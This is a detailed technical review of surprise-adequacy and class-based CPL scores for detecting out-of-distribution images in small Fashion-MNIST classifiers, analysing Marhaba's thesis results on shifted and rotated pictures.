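A later variant, which Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trace to work on autonomous driving, uses the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the mean vector of a class and C its covariance matrix, this distance is

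M(x) = √[ (α(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (α(x) − μ) ]

With a single unit, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between the activation and the mean. With several units, it also accounts for which activations usually rise and fall together. It works best if each class's activations form a single elliptical cloud. If long-sleeved and short-sleeved shirts in the same class formed separate clouds, a picture halfway between them would get a low score even if no training picture were near it. The distance also requires a covariance matrix, which has 524,800 distinct entries for a layer of 1,024 units. Fashion-MNIST has only about 6,000 training pictures per class from which to estimate them.

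### Early tests and the choice of layer

Kim and colleagues tested LSA and DSA on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Ordinary test pictures with higher scores were harder for the networks to classify. They also made adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly so that a network mislabels them, and measured how well the scores separated these from the originals. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered picture scores higher than a randomly chosen original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

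With all units included, the AUC of DSA was between 0.97 and 0.99 for five kinds of attack on the digits, and between 0.72 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. The choice of layer made a large difference. When Kim and colleagues computed LSA from the first layer of the digit network, its AUC for the strong Carlini and Wagner attack was 0.99. In the last hidden layer it was 0.38, so the altered digits usually received lower surprise scores than the originals.

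This matters for Marhaba, who used only the penultimate layer, partly because it has fewer units than the whole network and so needs less computation. She also cites Kim and colleagues as evidence that the final layers work best for handwritten digits, but in their results the last hidden layer of the digit network gave the lowest AUC for four of the five attacks, with both LSA and DSA. On CIFAR-10, the deepest layer was best for DSA against three attacks, while LSA showed no clear pattern. None of these tests used shifted images, so they don't show which layer would best detect a shift.

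### Marhaba's computational profile likelihood

Marhaba found that the activations in her networks did not follow a normal distribution, so she described them with histograms. Although her score is called the computational profile likelihood (CPL), a higher value means a more unusual picture.

The calculation starts from X_k, the n_k training pictures of class k that the network classifies correctly. For each unit i in the penultimate layer, she computes the mean and standard deviation of its activations over these pictures:

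μ_i = (1/n_k) Σ_(z in X_k) α_i(z)

σ_i = √[ (1/n_k) Σ_(z in X_k) (α_i(z) − μ_i)² ]

She then divides the unit's range into bins of width σ_i, so that a unit with widely varying activations gets wide bins. The probability of a bin b is the share of the training pictures that fall into it:

p_i(b) = (number of pictures in X_k with α_i in b) / n_k

An empty bin would have a probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so she gives every empty bin a very low probability ε instead. For a new picture x, let b_i(x) be the bin that contains its activation of unit i. The score is

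CPL(x, k) = −Σ_i log p_i(b_i(x))

The thesis does not state the value of ε, the positions of the bin edges or the base of the logarithm. It also gives no rule for a unit that outputs zero for every picture in X_k. Such a unit has a standard deviation of zero, so its bins have no width. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping units with very low variance.

LSA estimates one density for the whole vector, while CPL builds a separate histogram for every unit and adds up the results. Marhaba presents CPL as a development of Kim and colleagues' work that replaces a Gaussian distribution with histograms and treats each class separately, but these differences are smaller. LSA uses Gaussian bumps only for smoothing, and Kim and colleagues already computed it per class.

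### A layer of three units

Suppose the penultimate layer has three units, A, B and C, and the correctly classified training images of shirts give the histograms below. The bins start at zero and are one standard deviation wide.

| Unit | Bin width | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Bin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | empty |
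| C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Unit B is silent for most shirts, as ReLU units often are. Let ε be 0.00001 and use natural logarithms. A centred shirt and a shifted copy might then have these activations and scores:

| Unit | Centred shirt | p | −log p | Shifted shirt | p | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 3.4 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 4.2 | 0.00001 | 11.51 |
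| C | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| CPL | | | 2.06 | | | 14.29 |

Most of the increase comes from unit B, whose activation falls in a bin that no training shirt occupied. Unit B's contribution depends on ε. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰, the shifted shirt would score 25.80.

The contribution also has an upper limit. If unit B output 42 instead of 4.2, it would be about 42 standard deviations from its mean instead of about four, but the CPL would stay at 14.29, while the Mahalanobis distance would keep growing. CPL therefore doesn't capture how far an activation lies outside the training range, which Kim and colleagues also found missing from the older coverage measures.

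Within the training range, the score changes in jumps. Raising unit A from 7.9 to 8.1 moves it from the fourth bin to the fifth and increases its contribution from 1.39 to 3.00, while raising it from 6.1 to 7.9 has no effect.

### What multiplying the probabilities assumes

Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Marhaba describes the product as the joint probability of all the units in the layer, but this is correct only if the units are independent given the class. For example, once we know that a picture shows a shirt, knowing one unit's activation must not help us predict the others.

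Penultimate units are unlikely to meet this condition, since they all take the same feature maps as input. For example, two units might both be active in half of the training shirts and both inactive in the other half. The true probability that both are active is 0.5, but the product of their separate probabilities is 0.25, because it counts the same evidence twice. The product is also 0.25 for a picture in which only one of them is active, which never happened in training. CPL can't distinguish this new combination from a normal one, because each activation is ordinary by itself. LSA, DSA and the Mahalanobis distance compare whole vectors, so they could detect the difference.

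The assumption harms the detector less than it harms the interpretation of CPL as a probability. Marhaba sets each threshold from the CPL values of training pictures, so any double counting affects both the threshold and the score. Correlated units still have more influence than they should.

### Thresholds of 1.5, 2 and 3 sigma

Typical CPL values differ between classes, so Marhaba computes the mean m_k and standard deviation s_k of the CPL over the correctly classified training pictures of each class. She calls a picture out of distribution if its score lies more than 1.5, 2 or 3 standard deviations above the mean:

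(CPL(x, k) − m_k) / s_k > 1.5, 2 or 3

If the three units in the example are independent, the training shirts have a mean CPL of 3.43 and a standard deviation of 1.29. The cut-offs are then about 5.4, 6.0 and 7.3. The centred shirt's score is below all three, and the shifted shirt's is far above them.

This formula follows Marhaba's verbal description of the thresholds as standard deviations above the mean. But her equation 4.8 divides the CPL by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean. With that equation, the centred shirt in the example would score 2.06/1.29, or about 1.6, which exceeds the threshold of 1.5. No picture could score lower, because each of the centred shirt's activations is in the most common bin, so the detector would flag every shirt.

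Judging by her results, she did subtract the mean. In one of her networks, half of the training pictures in class 0 (T-shirts and tops) had a CPL below 398, about 94% were below 832 and 98% below 1,012. A standard deviation of roughly 230 would fit these figures. Under the printed equation, the threshold of 1.5 would then correspond to a CPL of about 345 and flag more than half of the class, but Marhaba reports that it flagged only about 8% of the training pictures.

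The table gives the share of unmodified images above each threshold, averaged over the ten network structures, alongside the share expected for a normal distribution.

| Threshold | Normal distribution | Training pictures | Test pictures | Test pictures, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 sigma | 6.7% | 8.2% | 12.1% | 9.0–14.4% |
| 2 sigma | 2.3% | 4.6% | 8.4% | 5.7–9.7% |
| 3 sigma | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 2.6–5.4% |

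The CPL distribution evidently has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. At 3 sigma, the detector flags about ten times as many training pictures as it would if the distribution were normal, so the usual rule for converting sigmas into a false-alarm rate doesn't apply.

Unmodified test pictures exceed the thresholds more often than training pictures, even though both come from the same collection. One reason is that the networks misclassify more of the test pictures. Another is that the training pictures used to set the threshold are also used to build the histograms. A picture in X_k can't land in an empty bin because its own activation is counted there, but a test picture can. With about 6,000 training pictures, a bin that holds just one of them contributes 8.7 to the CPL, and an empty bin contributes more if ε is smaller than 1/6,000.

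Therefore, ε raises the scores of new pictures without affecting the thresholds, so the share of shifted pictures that the detector flags depends partly on the value of ε, which the thesis does not report. The base of the logarithm does not matter, because it rescales the scores, their mean and their standard deviation equally. Setting the thresholds on a separate set of unmodified pictures would remove the advantage of the training pictures and give a more realistic false-alarm rate.

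The difference between training and test pictures is still small compared with the effect of random noise. Marhaba compared the two sets class by class, using only correctly classified pictures. Cliff's delta is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 or −1 if the groups do not overlap. Its absolute value was at most 0.14 for this comparison, but at least 0.99 for pictures made of random pixels, in every class to which the network assigned any of them. CPL can therefore recognize noise, though this is a much easier test than a shirt shifted by three pixels.

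### The reference class

The class k in CPL(x, k) could be the network's predicted class or the picture's true class. Marhaba's definition uses the predicted class. However, she writes in the introduction to her results on separating pictures that comparisons between sets of pictures use the predicted class, while the sigma thresholds for individual pictures use the true class.

The true and predicted classes are the same for correctly classified pictures but differ for misclassified ones, which are the most important for a detector to catch. Suppose the network labels the shifted shirt in the example "Coat", and its three activations fall in bins with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 among training coats. The picture's CPL is 14.29 as a shirt but only 3.32 as a coat. A detector that used the true class would flag the picture, while one that used the predicted class might accept it as a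 normal coat.

A detector in use has no access to the true class, which the classifier is there to predict. A network usually mislabels a picture because the picture's activations look less like those of the true class and more like those of another. So if Marhaba's threshold results use the true class, as her description indicates, they probably overstate how many misclassified pictures a real detector would catch.

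### Reliability across training runs

Training starts from random weights and often involves other random choices. Two networks with the same structure and nearly the same accuracy can therefore have different weights, and so different activations for the same picture. To test how much this matters, Weiss and colleagues trained one digit classifier 100 times. They computed LSA and DSA for the MNIST test pictures and for two altered versions of them, one adversarial and one with realistic corruptions such as changed contrast.

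| Score and altered pictures | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, adversarial | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| LSA, adversarial | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| DSA, corrupted | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| LSA, corrupted | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

Both scores were well above chance in this test, which supports Kim and colleagues' original finding, but they did worse on the realistic corruptions than on the adversarial pictures. LSA varied more between runs than DSA. Its AUC for adversarial pictures ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, so a researcher who trained only one network could misjudge the method. The variation also depended on the width of the Gaussian bumps. Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results.

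These figures may understate the problem for individual pictures. An AUC summarizes the ranking of thousands of pictures, so it can stay the same while many of them change rank. It also doesn't depend on a threshold. Two networks with equal AUCs could flag different pictures, and a different share of them, at a threshold of 3 sigma.

Marhaba's results allow a similar check on CPL. She trained five networks with the same structure but different starting weights and different random divisions of Fashion-MNIST into training and test pictures. At 3 sigma, they flagged between 4.0% and 4.4% of unmodified test pictures. For one adversarial attack, which changes the pixels with the most influence on the class scores, they flagged between 45.7% and 48.5% of the altered pictures, while her ten different structures flagged between 52.2% and 86.6%.

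The five networks share a structure that was also one of the ten, yet all five flagged a smaller percentage than any of the ten. So a sixth network with this structure must have flagged at least 52.2%, well above the range of the other five. Either five runs were too few to show the full variation, or the sixth network differed in some other way. In both cases, a percentage from a single network is weak evidence for general claims about CPL.

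### Comparisons with other scores

Weiss and colleagues also reviewed 105 citations of Kim and colleagues and found 15 papers that used surprise scores in an experiment. Seven used them as a baseline for a new method, four as a standard for judging other measures, and four as part of a larger technique. The new methods generally outperformed the baseline, though Weiss and colleagues point out that most had different aims, such as deciding which test pictures to examine first.

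Computation time has been another obstacle, since DSA compares each new picture with the whole training set. Weiss and colleagues reorganized the code and reduced the time for 10,000 digits from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds on a laptop. They also found that DSA detected adversarial digits almost as well with a random third of the training pictures, with a loss of less than 1%. LSA needed about half. A moderately sized sample of the training set can therefore be enough, at least for simple pictures.

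In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) studied networks given some extra training on a new kind of picture. They wanted to find as many misclassified pictures as possible while labelling only a few by hand. They compared their method with ten others, including LSA, DSA and the Mahalanobis score, on digits, Fashion-MNIST and two sets of small photographs. The pictures had corruptions such as noise, blots or altered brightness.

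Their main table covers 23 networks and four labelling budgets, from 1% to 10% of the test pictures, and lists the strongest of the ten older methods in each of the 92 cases. None of the three surprise scores was the strongest in any case. In a few cases, the strongest method was one minus the highest softmax probability, which requires no record of training activations.

This is substantial evidence against using these scores to find misclassified pictures, but the scores may still detect unusual activations, since a picture can have unusual activations and still receive the right label. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not test CPL, and none of their corruptions shifted the picture.

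Training activations can still be useful for this purpose. DATIS, which relies on them, was the strongest of the older methods in 27 of the 92 cases. It finds the training pictures whose activations are nearest to those of the new picture and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then takes the other class with the most weight and divides that weight by the predicted class's total. A high ratio means that nearby training pictures support a different label. Like DSA, DATIS uses distances to training pictures, but it considers several neighbours and their true labels, while DSA uses a single nearest neighbour in the predicted class.

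## How surprise grows with the size of the shift

Marhaba shifted Fashion-MNIST images by 1 to 15 pixels and counted how many had a CPL above her thresholds. The share rises steeply between one and three pixels. Beyond three pixels, it varies greatly between networks, and some of the flagged images still receive the right label.

### The networks and the pictures

The experiment covered ten small network structures. One, v0, is a variant of LeNet, an early convolutional network. It applies 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and max pooling, then 64 filters and max pooling. The flattened result feeds a dense layer of 1,024 units, followed by the ten class outputs. The other nine have one to three convolutional layers and one or two dense layers before the outputs. Four of them use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training. The penultimate layers have between 128 and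 1,024 units.

All ten structures flatten their last feature maps instead of using global average pooling, so even a small shift of the garment can change their penultimate activations. On unshifted test images, the ten structures were 91.1% to 92.9% accurate, and the five retrained copies of v0 were 91.0% to 91.9% accurate.

Marhaba shifted each 28 × 28 picture n pixels along both axes, for odd n from 1 to 15. The garment therefore moves n√2 pixels, which is 4.2 when n is 3. The part of the picture that stays in view has (28 − n)² pixels, which is 729 of the 784 when n is 1, 289 when n is 11 and 169 when n is 15. Marhaba does not specify what fills the vacated pixels. They are probably blank, because she describes pictures rotated about a corner as eventually leaving the frame, which they could not do if they wrapped round.

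The shifted pictures are copies of training pictures, so the natural baseline is the share of unshifted training pictures above the threshold. At a threshold of 3 sigma, that share is 1.4%, compared with 4.3% for unshifted test pictures.

### Accuracy and the share flagged

The table gives average accuracy and the average share of pictures above the 3-sigma threshold, with the lowest and highest values among the networks in brackets. The first row is for unshifted training pictures.

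| Shift | Ten structures: accuracy | Ten structures: flagged | Five copies of v0: accuracy | Five copies of v0: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 1.4% (1.3–1.5) | 98.0% | 1.4% (1.3–1.5) |
| 1 | 90.4% | 9.3% (5.4–11.7) | 88.0% | 7.6% (6.9–8.5) |
| 3 | 44.1% | 57.1% (41.7–71.3) | 41.5% | 48.7% (45.1–52.0) |
| 5 | 14.1% | 63.3% (38.3–78.6) | 12.9% | 69.0% (58.8–77.3) |
| 7 | 8.9% | 65.0% (34.7–90.5) | 8.5% | 82.1% (73.8–91.9) |
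| 9 | 6.4% | 68.2% (37.0–96.7) | 7.5% | 90.7% (83.4–98.0) |
| 11 | 8.1% | 70.7% (29.1–98.9) | 8.7% | 97.3% (94.7–99.1) |
| 13 | 10.4% | 69.7% (24.8–99.7) | 9.5% | 98.8% (97.3–99.9) |
| 15 | 12.4% | 65.2% (17.1–99.7) | 10.6% | 98.2% (96.8–99.8) |

Across the ten structures, a one-pixel shift makes a training picture's score more than six times as likely to exceed the threshold. Even so, the shifted pictures exceed it only about twice as often as new, unshifted pictures. Marhaba describes the scores after a one-pixel shift as indistinguishable from those of the training set, based on her plots of misclassified pictures. The table shows a clear difference, but it is small enough to miss in a plot of several thousand points.

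When the shift increases from one pixel to three, the average share flagged rises by 48 percentage points and accuracy falls by 46. The experiment did not include a two-pixel shift, so we can't tell whether the change is gradual or concentrated in one step.

Beyond three pixels, the share of pictures flagged keeps rising in the five copies of v0 until nearly every picture is above the threshold. In the ten structures, the average share rises by only 14 points between three and 11 pixels and then falls.

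Accuracy is lowest at nine pixels, where the ten structures are right 6.4% of the time. It then recovers slightly, but probably not because the networks recognize the garments again. At 15 pixels, more than three quarters of the original picture is out of view, and a network that gave every picture the same label would be right about 10% of the time.

### Which pictures the detector rejects

The share flagged combines two groups, pictures with a wrong label and pictures with a correct one. The thesis reports the share of pictures that are correctly labelled with no threshold, and the share that are correctly labelled and also below the threshold. The difference is the share that the detector rejects despite their correct labels, and the same subtraction works for errors. For the ten structures at 3 sigma, this gives the following percentages of all shifted pictures:

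| Shift | Correct, accepted | Correct, flagged | Wrong, flagged | Wrong, accepted | Accuracy among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.1 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 91.6% |
| 3 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 34.5 | 21.4 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 56.5 | 29.4 | 19.9% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 59.8 | 31.3 | 10.6% |
| 11 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 65.1 | 26.8 | 8.5% |
| 15 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 57.5 | 30.1 | 13.5% |

After a one-pixel shift, the classifier correctly labels nearly four in five of the flagged pictures. The detector catches only about a fifth of the errors (2.0 of 9.6 percentage points).

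At a shift of three pixels, the detector flags 62% of the errors (34.5 of the 55.9 percentage points), but it also flags 51% of the correctly labelled pictures. The two rates become nearly equal for large shifts. At 11 pixels, it flags 71% of the errors and 69% of the correctly labelled pictures, so a flag is almost no help in judging whether the label is right.

The last column shows how accurate the labels of accepted pictures are. At a shift of three pixels, discarding everything above the threshold raises accuracy from 44.1% to only 50.1%. A threshold of 1.5 sigma raises it to about 59%, but the detector then accepts only 22% of the pictures.

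These rates are averages over ten networks, so individual networks may separate errors from correctly classified pictures better or worse. In the five copies of v0, the detector flags 83% of errors and 71% of correctly classified pictures at seven pixels, a larger difference than in the ten structures. If the thresholds use the true class, as the thesis indicates, a detector that uses the predicted class instead would probably catch fewer errors.

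### The "No-Harm" measure

Marhaba summarizes her results with a measure called No-Harm, the share of pictures that are either correctly labelled or flagged:

No-Harm = (correct and accepted + correct and flagged + wrong and flagged) / all pictures

No-Harm is 100% minus the percentage of pictures that the network mislabels and the detector accepts. For the ten structures at three pixels, it is 21.5 + 22.6 + 34.5 = 78.6%. More than a quarter of this total comes from pictures that the network labelled correctly but the detector rejected.

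No-Harm never falls as the threshold gets lower, and a detector that rejected every picture would score 100%. The five copies of v0 come close to this at 11 pixels, where their No-Harm score is 97.5% but only 0.2% of pictures are both classified correctly and accepted.

The measure makes sense if a missed error is dangerous and a false alarm does little harm, for example because a person can check each flagged picture. She mentions aircraft and medicine as possible uses. She also reports the share of correct pictures that remain, so readers can work out what share is lost to false alarms, but the No-Harm score doesn't include this loss.

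According to the thesis abstract, filtering can remove up to 70% to 90% of misclassifications, often without a significant loss of correct predictions. For shifts of three pixels or more, the ten structures remove 84% to 89% of errors at 1.5 sigma, but they also lose more than two thirds of their correct predictions. At one pixel, the same threshold removes 40% of errors and 20% of correct predictions.

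The claim fits some of the adversarial attacks better. For the attack that changes the most influential pixels, the five copies of v0 removed 72% of errors at 1.5 sigma and lost only 0.8 of their 10.0 points of correct predictions.

*Identification of Out-of-Distribution Cases of CNN using Class-Based Surprise Adequacy* (Marhaba, Merlo and colleagues, 2022), a conference poster on the same method, gives the 70% to 90% range as the detection rate for out-of-distribution images rather than as the reduction in errors. For translated images, the detection rate depends mainly on the size of the shift. At 3 sigma, it averages 9.3% across the ten structures for a one-pixel shift and never gets far above 70%.

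### Differences between networks

When images are shifted by one pixel, the ten architectures flag between 5.4% and 11.7% of them as abnormal. At 15 pixels, the range is 17.1% to 99.7%, even though the architectures at the two extremes classify ordinary test images about equally well.

This spread also explains why the average falls after 11 pixels. The highest share stays close to 100%, while the lowest falls from 29.1% at 11 pixels to 17.1% at 15. At 15 pixels, each structure flags between 17.1% and 99.7% of the pictures, so at least five of the ten must be below the maximum for the average to be 65.2%. One possible reason for the low shares is that a nearly empty picture leaves many units at or near zero, which is also a common activation for ordinary pictures.

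The thesis gives only the average, minimum and maximum over the ten structures, so we can't tell which structures flag the fewest pictures. We also can't tell whether the number of penultimate units, the depth or the use of dropout affects how many pictures a structure flags.

Retraining v0 changes the results most at intermediate shifts. The five copies differ by at most two percentage points at one pixel and three at 15 pixels, but by up to 18 at five and seven pixels. At these intermediate shifts, many images probably have scores close to the threshold, so a small difference between networks can move many of them across it.

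### How far the scores move

The share of pictures flagged shows how many scores exceed a threshold, but not how far the scores have moved. For some groups of pictures, Marhaba also calculated the CPL value that best separates shifted pictures from training pictures. The share of training pictures below this cut-off equals the share of shifted pictures above it. Finding the cut-off requires the scores of both complete sets, so it describes how far apart the two sets are but can't be used to judge a single new picture.

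For example, she takes one copy of v0 and compares the shifted pictures from class 0 (T-shirts and tops) that it labels as class 6 ("Shirt") with the training pictures of shirts.

| Shift | Best cut-off | Shifted pictures above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 673 | 84.6% |
| 7 | 912 | 97.4% |
| 11 | 1,138 | 99.5% |
| 15 | 1,160 | 99.6% |

In this group, surprise grows steadily at first and then levels off. The cut-off rises by 239 between 3 and 7 pixels and by 226 between 7 and 11, but by only 22 between 11 and 15.

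To compare these values with the sigma thresholds, we need the mean and standard deviation for training shirts. The thesis doesn't list them, but an earlier paper does. Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test Cases*, introduced the same score under the name "distance" and tested it on one network. The thesis repeats several of the paper's statistical comparisons exactly, so this was probably one of its v0 networks. (The paper also specifies that the histogram bins start at zero.)

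In that network, training shirts had a mean score of 493 and a standard deviation of 179, which puts the 3-sigma threshold at 1,031. If the network in the translation example was similar, the four cut-offs are about 1.0, 2.3, 3.6 and 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. A 3-sigma threshold would then be too high to flag many of these T-shirts when they are shifted by three pixels, but it would flag nearly all of them at 11 pixels.

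Merlo and colleagues also gave the network 60,000 images of random pixels. It labelled 47,203 of them as shirts, with a mean score of 1,334. At a shift of 15 pixels, nearly all the T-shirts that the network labels as shirts score above 1,160, so the detector may rate some of them almost as unusual as noise.

### Differences between classes

Merlo and colleagues defined translations but did not test them. They rotated training pictures until the network gave a wrong label, then studied only these errors. They grouped the pictures by the network's predicted label. The table combines their figures for training pictures and misclassified rotated pictures. The threshold and the last column follow from the means and standard deviations they report.

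| Predicted class | Training mean | Standard deviation | 3-sigma threshold | Mean of rotated errors | Standard deviations above training mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or top | 458 | 208 | 1,081 | 1,366 | 4.4 |
| Trouser | 534 | 142 | 960 | 1,673 | 8.0 |
| Pullover | 437 | 173 | 957 | 642 | 1.2 |
| Dress | 533 | 139 | 949 | 934 | 2.9 |
| Coat | 453 | 159 | 932 | 870 | 2.6 |
| Sandal | 595 | 132 | 990 | 675 | 0.6 |
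| Shirt | 493 | 179 | 1,031 | 925 | 2.4 |
| Sneaker | 487 | 144 | 918 | 1,292 | 5.6 |
| Bag | 579 | 120 | 937 | 794 | 1.8 |
| Ankle boot | 469 | 115 | 815 | 1,285 | 7.1 |

The average rotated error exceeds the 3-sigma threshold in only four of the ten classes. A rotated picture that the network misclassifies as a sandal usually looks normal, while one that it misclassifies as trousers looks clearly abnormal. The thresholds also differ between classes, so a score of 900 would be abnormal for an ankle boot but acceptable in every other class.

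The thesis describes similar differences between classes for translations, though its evidence is mostly plots of a single network. After a one-pixel shift, many errors involve coats and shirts, and few involve ankle boots. At 11 pixels, some misclassified T-shirts still have scores within the training range, but hardly any coats or ankle boots do. This is at least consistent with the table, where T-shirts have the highest threshold and ankle boots the lowest.

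The network's errors also fall mostly into a few labels. It most often labels shifted T-shirts as T-shirts, dresses or shirts, and rarely as trousers, pullovers, sandals or sneakers. (The thesis lists ankle boots among both the common and the rare predictions.) At three pixels, many of the T-shirts mislabeled as dresses or shirts are still below even the 1.5-sigma threshold, but by seven pixels most are above it.

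An average over all classes can therefore be misleading about any one class. The thesis does not break down the translation percentages by class, so we can't calculate how often a shifted sandal or coat exceeds the threshold.

### Comparison with rotation

Marhaba also rotated the pictures, both about their centre and about the pixel in the upper left corner. Rotating a picture about a corner is the same as rotating it about its centre and then shifting it. The centre is 13.5√2, or about 19.1, pixels from the corner pixel, so a rotation by the angle θ moves it by

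2 × 19.1 × sin(θ/2)

pixels. This makes it possible to separate the effect of turning the picture from the effect of moving it. The results below are averages over the ten structures at 3 sigma.

| Change | Distance the centre moves | Accuracy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1 | 1.4 pixels | 90.4% | 9.3% |
| Corner rotation, 4° | 1.3 pixels | 87.8% | 8.3% |
| Centre rotation, 6° | 0 | 92.8% | 4.6% |
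| Shift of 3 | 4.2 pixels | 44.1% | 57.1% |
| Corner rotation, 12° | 4.0 pixels | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Centre rotation, 12° | 0 | 80.0% | 12.0% |
| Centre rotation, 24° | 0 | 44.0% | 36.0% |

A 12-degree rotation about the corner has almost the same effect as a shift of three, and it moves the centre of the picture almost as far. Rotating the picture by the same angle about its centre leaves accuracy at 80%, and only 12% of pictures exceed the threshold. Most of the damage from the corner rotation therefore comes from moving the garment. The five copies of v0 show the same pattern, with 48.7% of pictures flagged after the shift, 44.6% after the corner rotation and 7.1% after the centre rotation.

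The match is less close for larger changes. Rotating the picture by 20 degrees about the corner moves its centre 6.6 pixels, slightly less than a shift of five does. Accuracy is higher for the rotation than for the shift (22.6% versus 14.1%), but so is the share flagged (76.1% versus 63.3%).

Changes that reduce accuracy equally can be flagged at different rates. A shift of three and a 24-degree rotation about the centre both reduce accuracy to 44%, but the networks flag 57% of the shifted pictures and only 36% of the rotated ones. In the five copies of v0, a 30-degree rotation about the centre causes errors in 71% of pictures, and the detector catches only about a sixth of these errors. CPL is evidently better at detecting shifted garments than rotated ones, at least in these networks.

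### Limits of the evidence

The results come from one dataset of small, centred pictures with plain backgrounds. The diagonal shifts move the garments and also cut parts of them off. Marhaba did not test horizontal or vertical shifts separately, or shifts that keep the whole garment in view, so the figures don't separate the effect of the new position on surprise from the effect of the missing parts.

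She also shifted only training pictures. Unshifted test pictures already exceed the 3-sigma threshold three times as often as unshifted training pictures, so new pictures might be flagged more often after a small shift. This matters most for a one-pixel shift, which raises the share flagged by 7.9 percentage points in the ten structures, compared with a 2.9-point difference between unshifted training and test pictures.

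The thesis used only small networks with flattened, dense readouts and calculated CPL from the penultimate layer alone. In a network with global average pooling, the share of images flagged would probably rise more slowly as the shift grows. The thesis did not test this, nor did it test networks trained on shifted images.

Merlo and colleagues recommended repeating their work with other transformations and more networks, because results from a single network might not hold for others. The thesis did both, and its results varied widely among the ten structures, which shows that the concern was justified. Nobody outside the original group appears to have replicated the translation experiment. The poster isn't a replication, since it presents the group's own method and results.

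## Why a few pixels can be enough to cross the threshold

A diagonal shift of three pixels puts about half of Marhaba's pictures above the 3-sigma threshold. The way Xiao and colleagues framed the garments could contribute, and so could the dense layers, which have separate weights for every position. CPL may add to the effect because it sums small changes over hundreds of units, penalizes empty histogram bins heavily and uses a different class's histograms when the predicted label changes. The framing and the network structure are documented, but the thesis does not report the individual activations needed to determine how much each feature of CPL contributes.

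### Garments that fill the frame

Xiao and colleagues trimmed the background and scaled each garment's longer side to the full 28 pixels, so trousers run from the top row to the bottom and sneakers from the first column to the last. Each garment is centred to within half a pixel along its shorter side. Collars, sleeves and heels still vary in position between images, but the garment as a whole hardly moves.

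A one-pixel diagonal shift removes one row and one column, or 55 of the 784 pixels. If a picture of trousers shifts down and to the right, it loses the bottom row of the legs and a column on the right that is usually only background. The top row, which contains part of the waistband in nearly every training picture of trousers, becomes blank. A picture of a sneaker loses a column of the shoe and a row that is usually only background. Even the smallest shift creates the kind of blank edge that the trimming step removed from the training pictures.

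One pixel is also a large distance in such a small picture. It is 3.6% of the garment's longer side, and three pixels are 10.7%. Shifts of the same proportions in a photograph 224 pixels wide would be 8 and 24 pixels, so we can't compare these results directly with one-pixel tests on photographs.

MNIST's handwritten digits have wider margins than the garments, usually about four pixels, because each digit was scaled to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and placed with its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 frame. The digits' position is as fixed as that of the garments, but a small shift, such as one pixel diagonally, usually removes only blank pixels and replaces them with other blank pixels.

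Classifiers are more accurate on shifted digits than on shifted garments. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, a standard digit classifier was still 89.8% accurate under the worst of 25 shifts of up to three pixels, while Marhaba's garment classifiers were only 44% accurate after a diagonal shift of three. The garments' lack of a margin may be part of the reason. But digits are also easier to classify than garments, the two studies used different networks, and accuracy doesn't measure surprise.

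### Position in the network

Marhaba's ten structures have flattened readouts, so their penultimate activations can change when a garment moves, but we can't infer the size of the change from this alone.

She tested only odd shifts, which adds another source of change. Every structure contains at least one max pooling layer with 2 by 2 windows. With the usual stride of 2, an odd shift groups the values into different windows, so the pooled map isn't just a shifted copy of the original. It isn't clear how much this affects surprise, because a flattened readout also responds to a map that has only shifted.

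### How small changes add up

A simplified version of the score shows why many small changes can matter. Suppose that the penultimate layer has n independent units and that, over the training pictures of a class, each unit's activation is normally distributed. Let z_i be the number of standard deviations between the activation of unit i and its mean. The negative logarithm of a normal density is z²/2 plus a constant, so the score is

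S = constant + ½ Σ_i z_i²

For training pictures, z_i² has mean 1 and variance 2. Each term of the sum, including the factor of ½, therefore has variance ½, and S has standard deviation √(n/2).

Now suppose that shifting the pictures moves the mean of every unit by δ standard deviations without changing its spread. The mean of z_i² rises from 1 to 1 + δ², so the average score rises by nδ²/2. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the increase is

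(nδ²/2) / √(n/2) = δ² √(n/2)

The increase is proportional to n, while the normal variation in the score grows only with the square root of n. A smaller change is therefore enough to cross the threshold in a wider layer. The average shifted picture reaches the 3-sigma threshold when δ is about 0.36 in a layer with 1,024 units, and about 0.61 in one with 128.

A displacement of 0.36 standard deviations would be unremarkable in any one unit, since about 72% of its training activations are further than that from the mean. It is detectable only because all the units move. They can move in different directions because δ is squared, and if they move by different amounts, δ² is the average of the squared displacements.

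The share of shifted pictures above the threshold rises steeply with δ. If we treat the sum over 1,024 units as normally distributed, about 2% of shifted pictures exceed 3 sigma at δ = 0.2, 19% at 0.3, 70% at 0.4 and 98% at 0.5.

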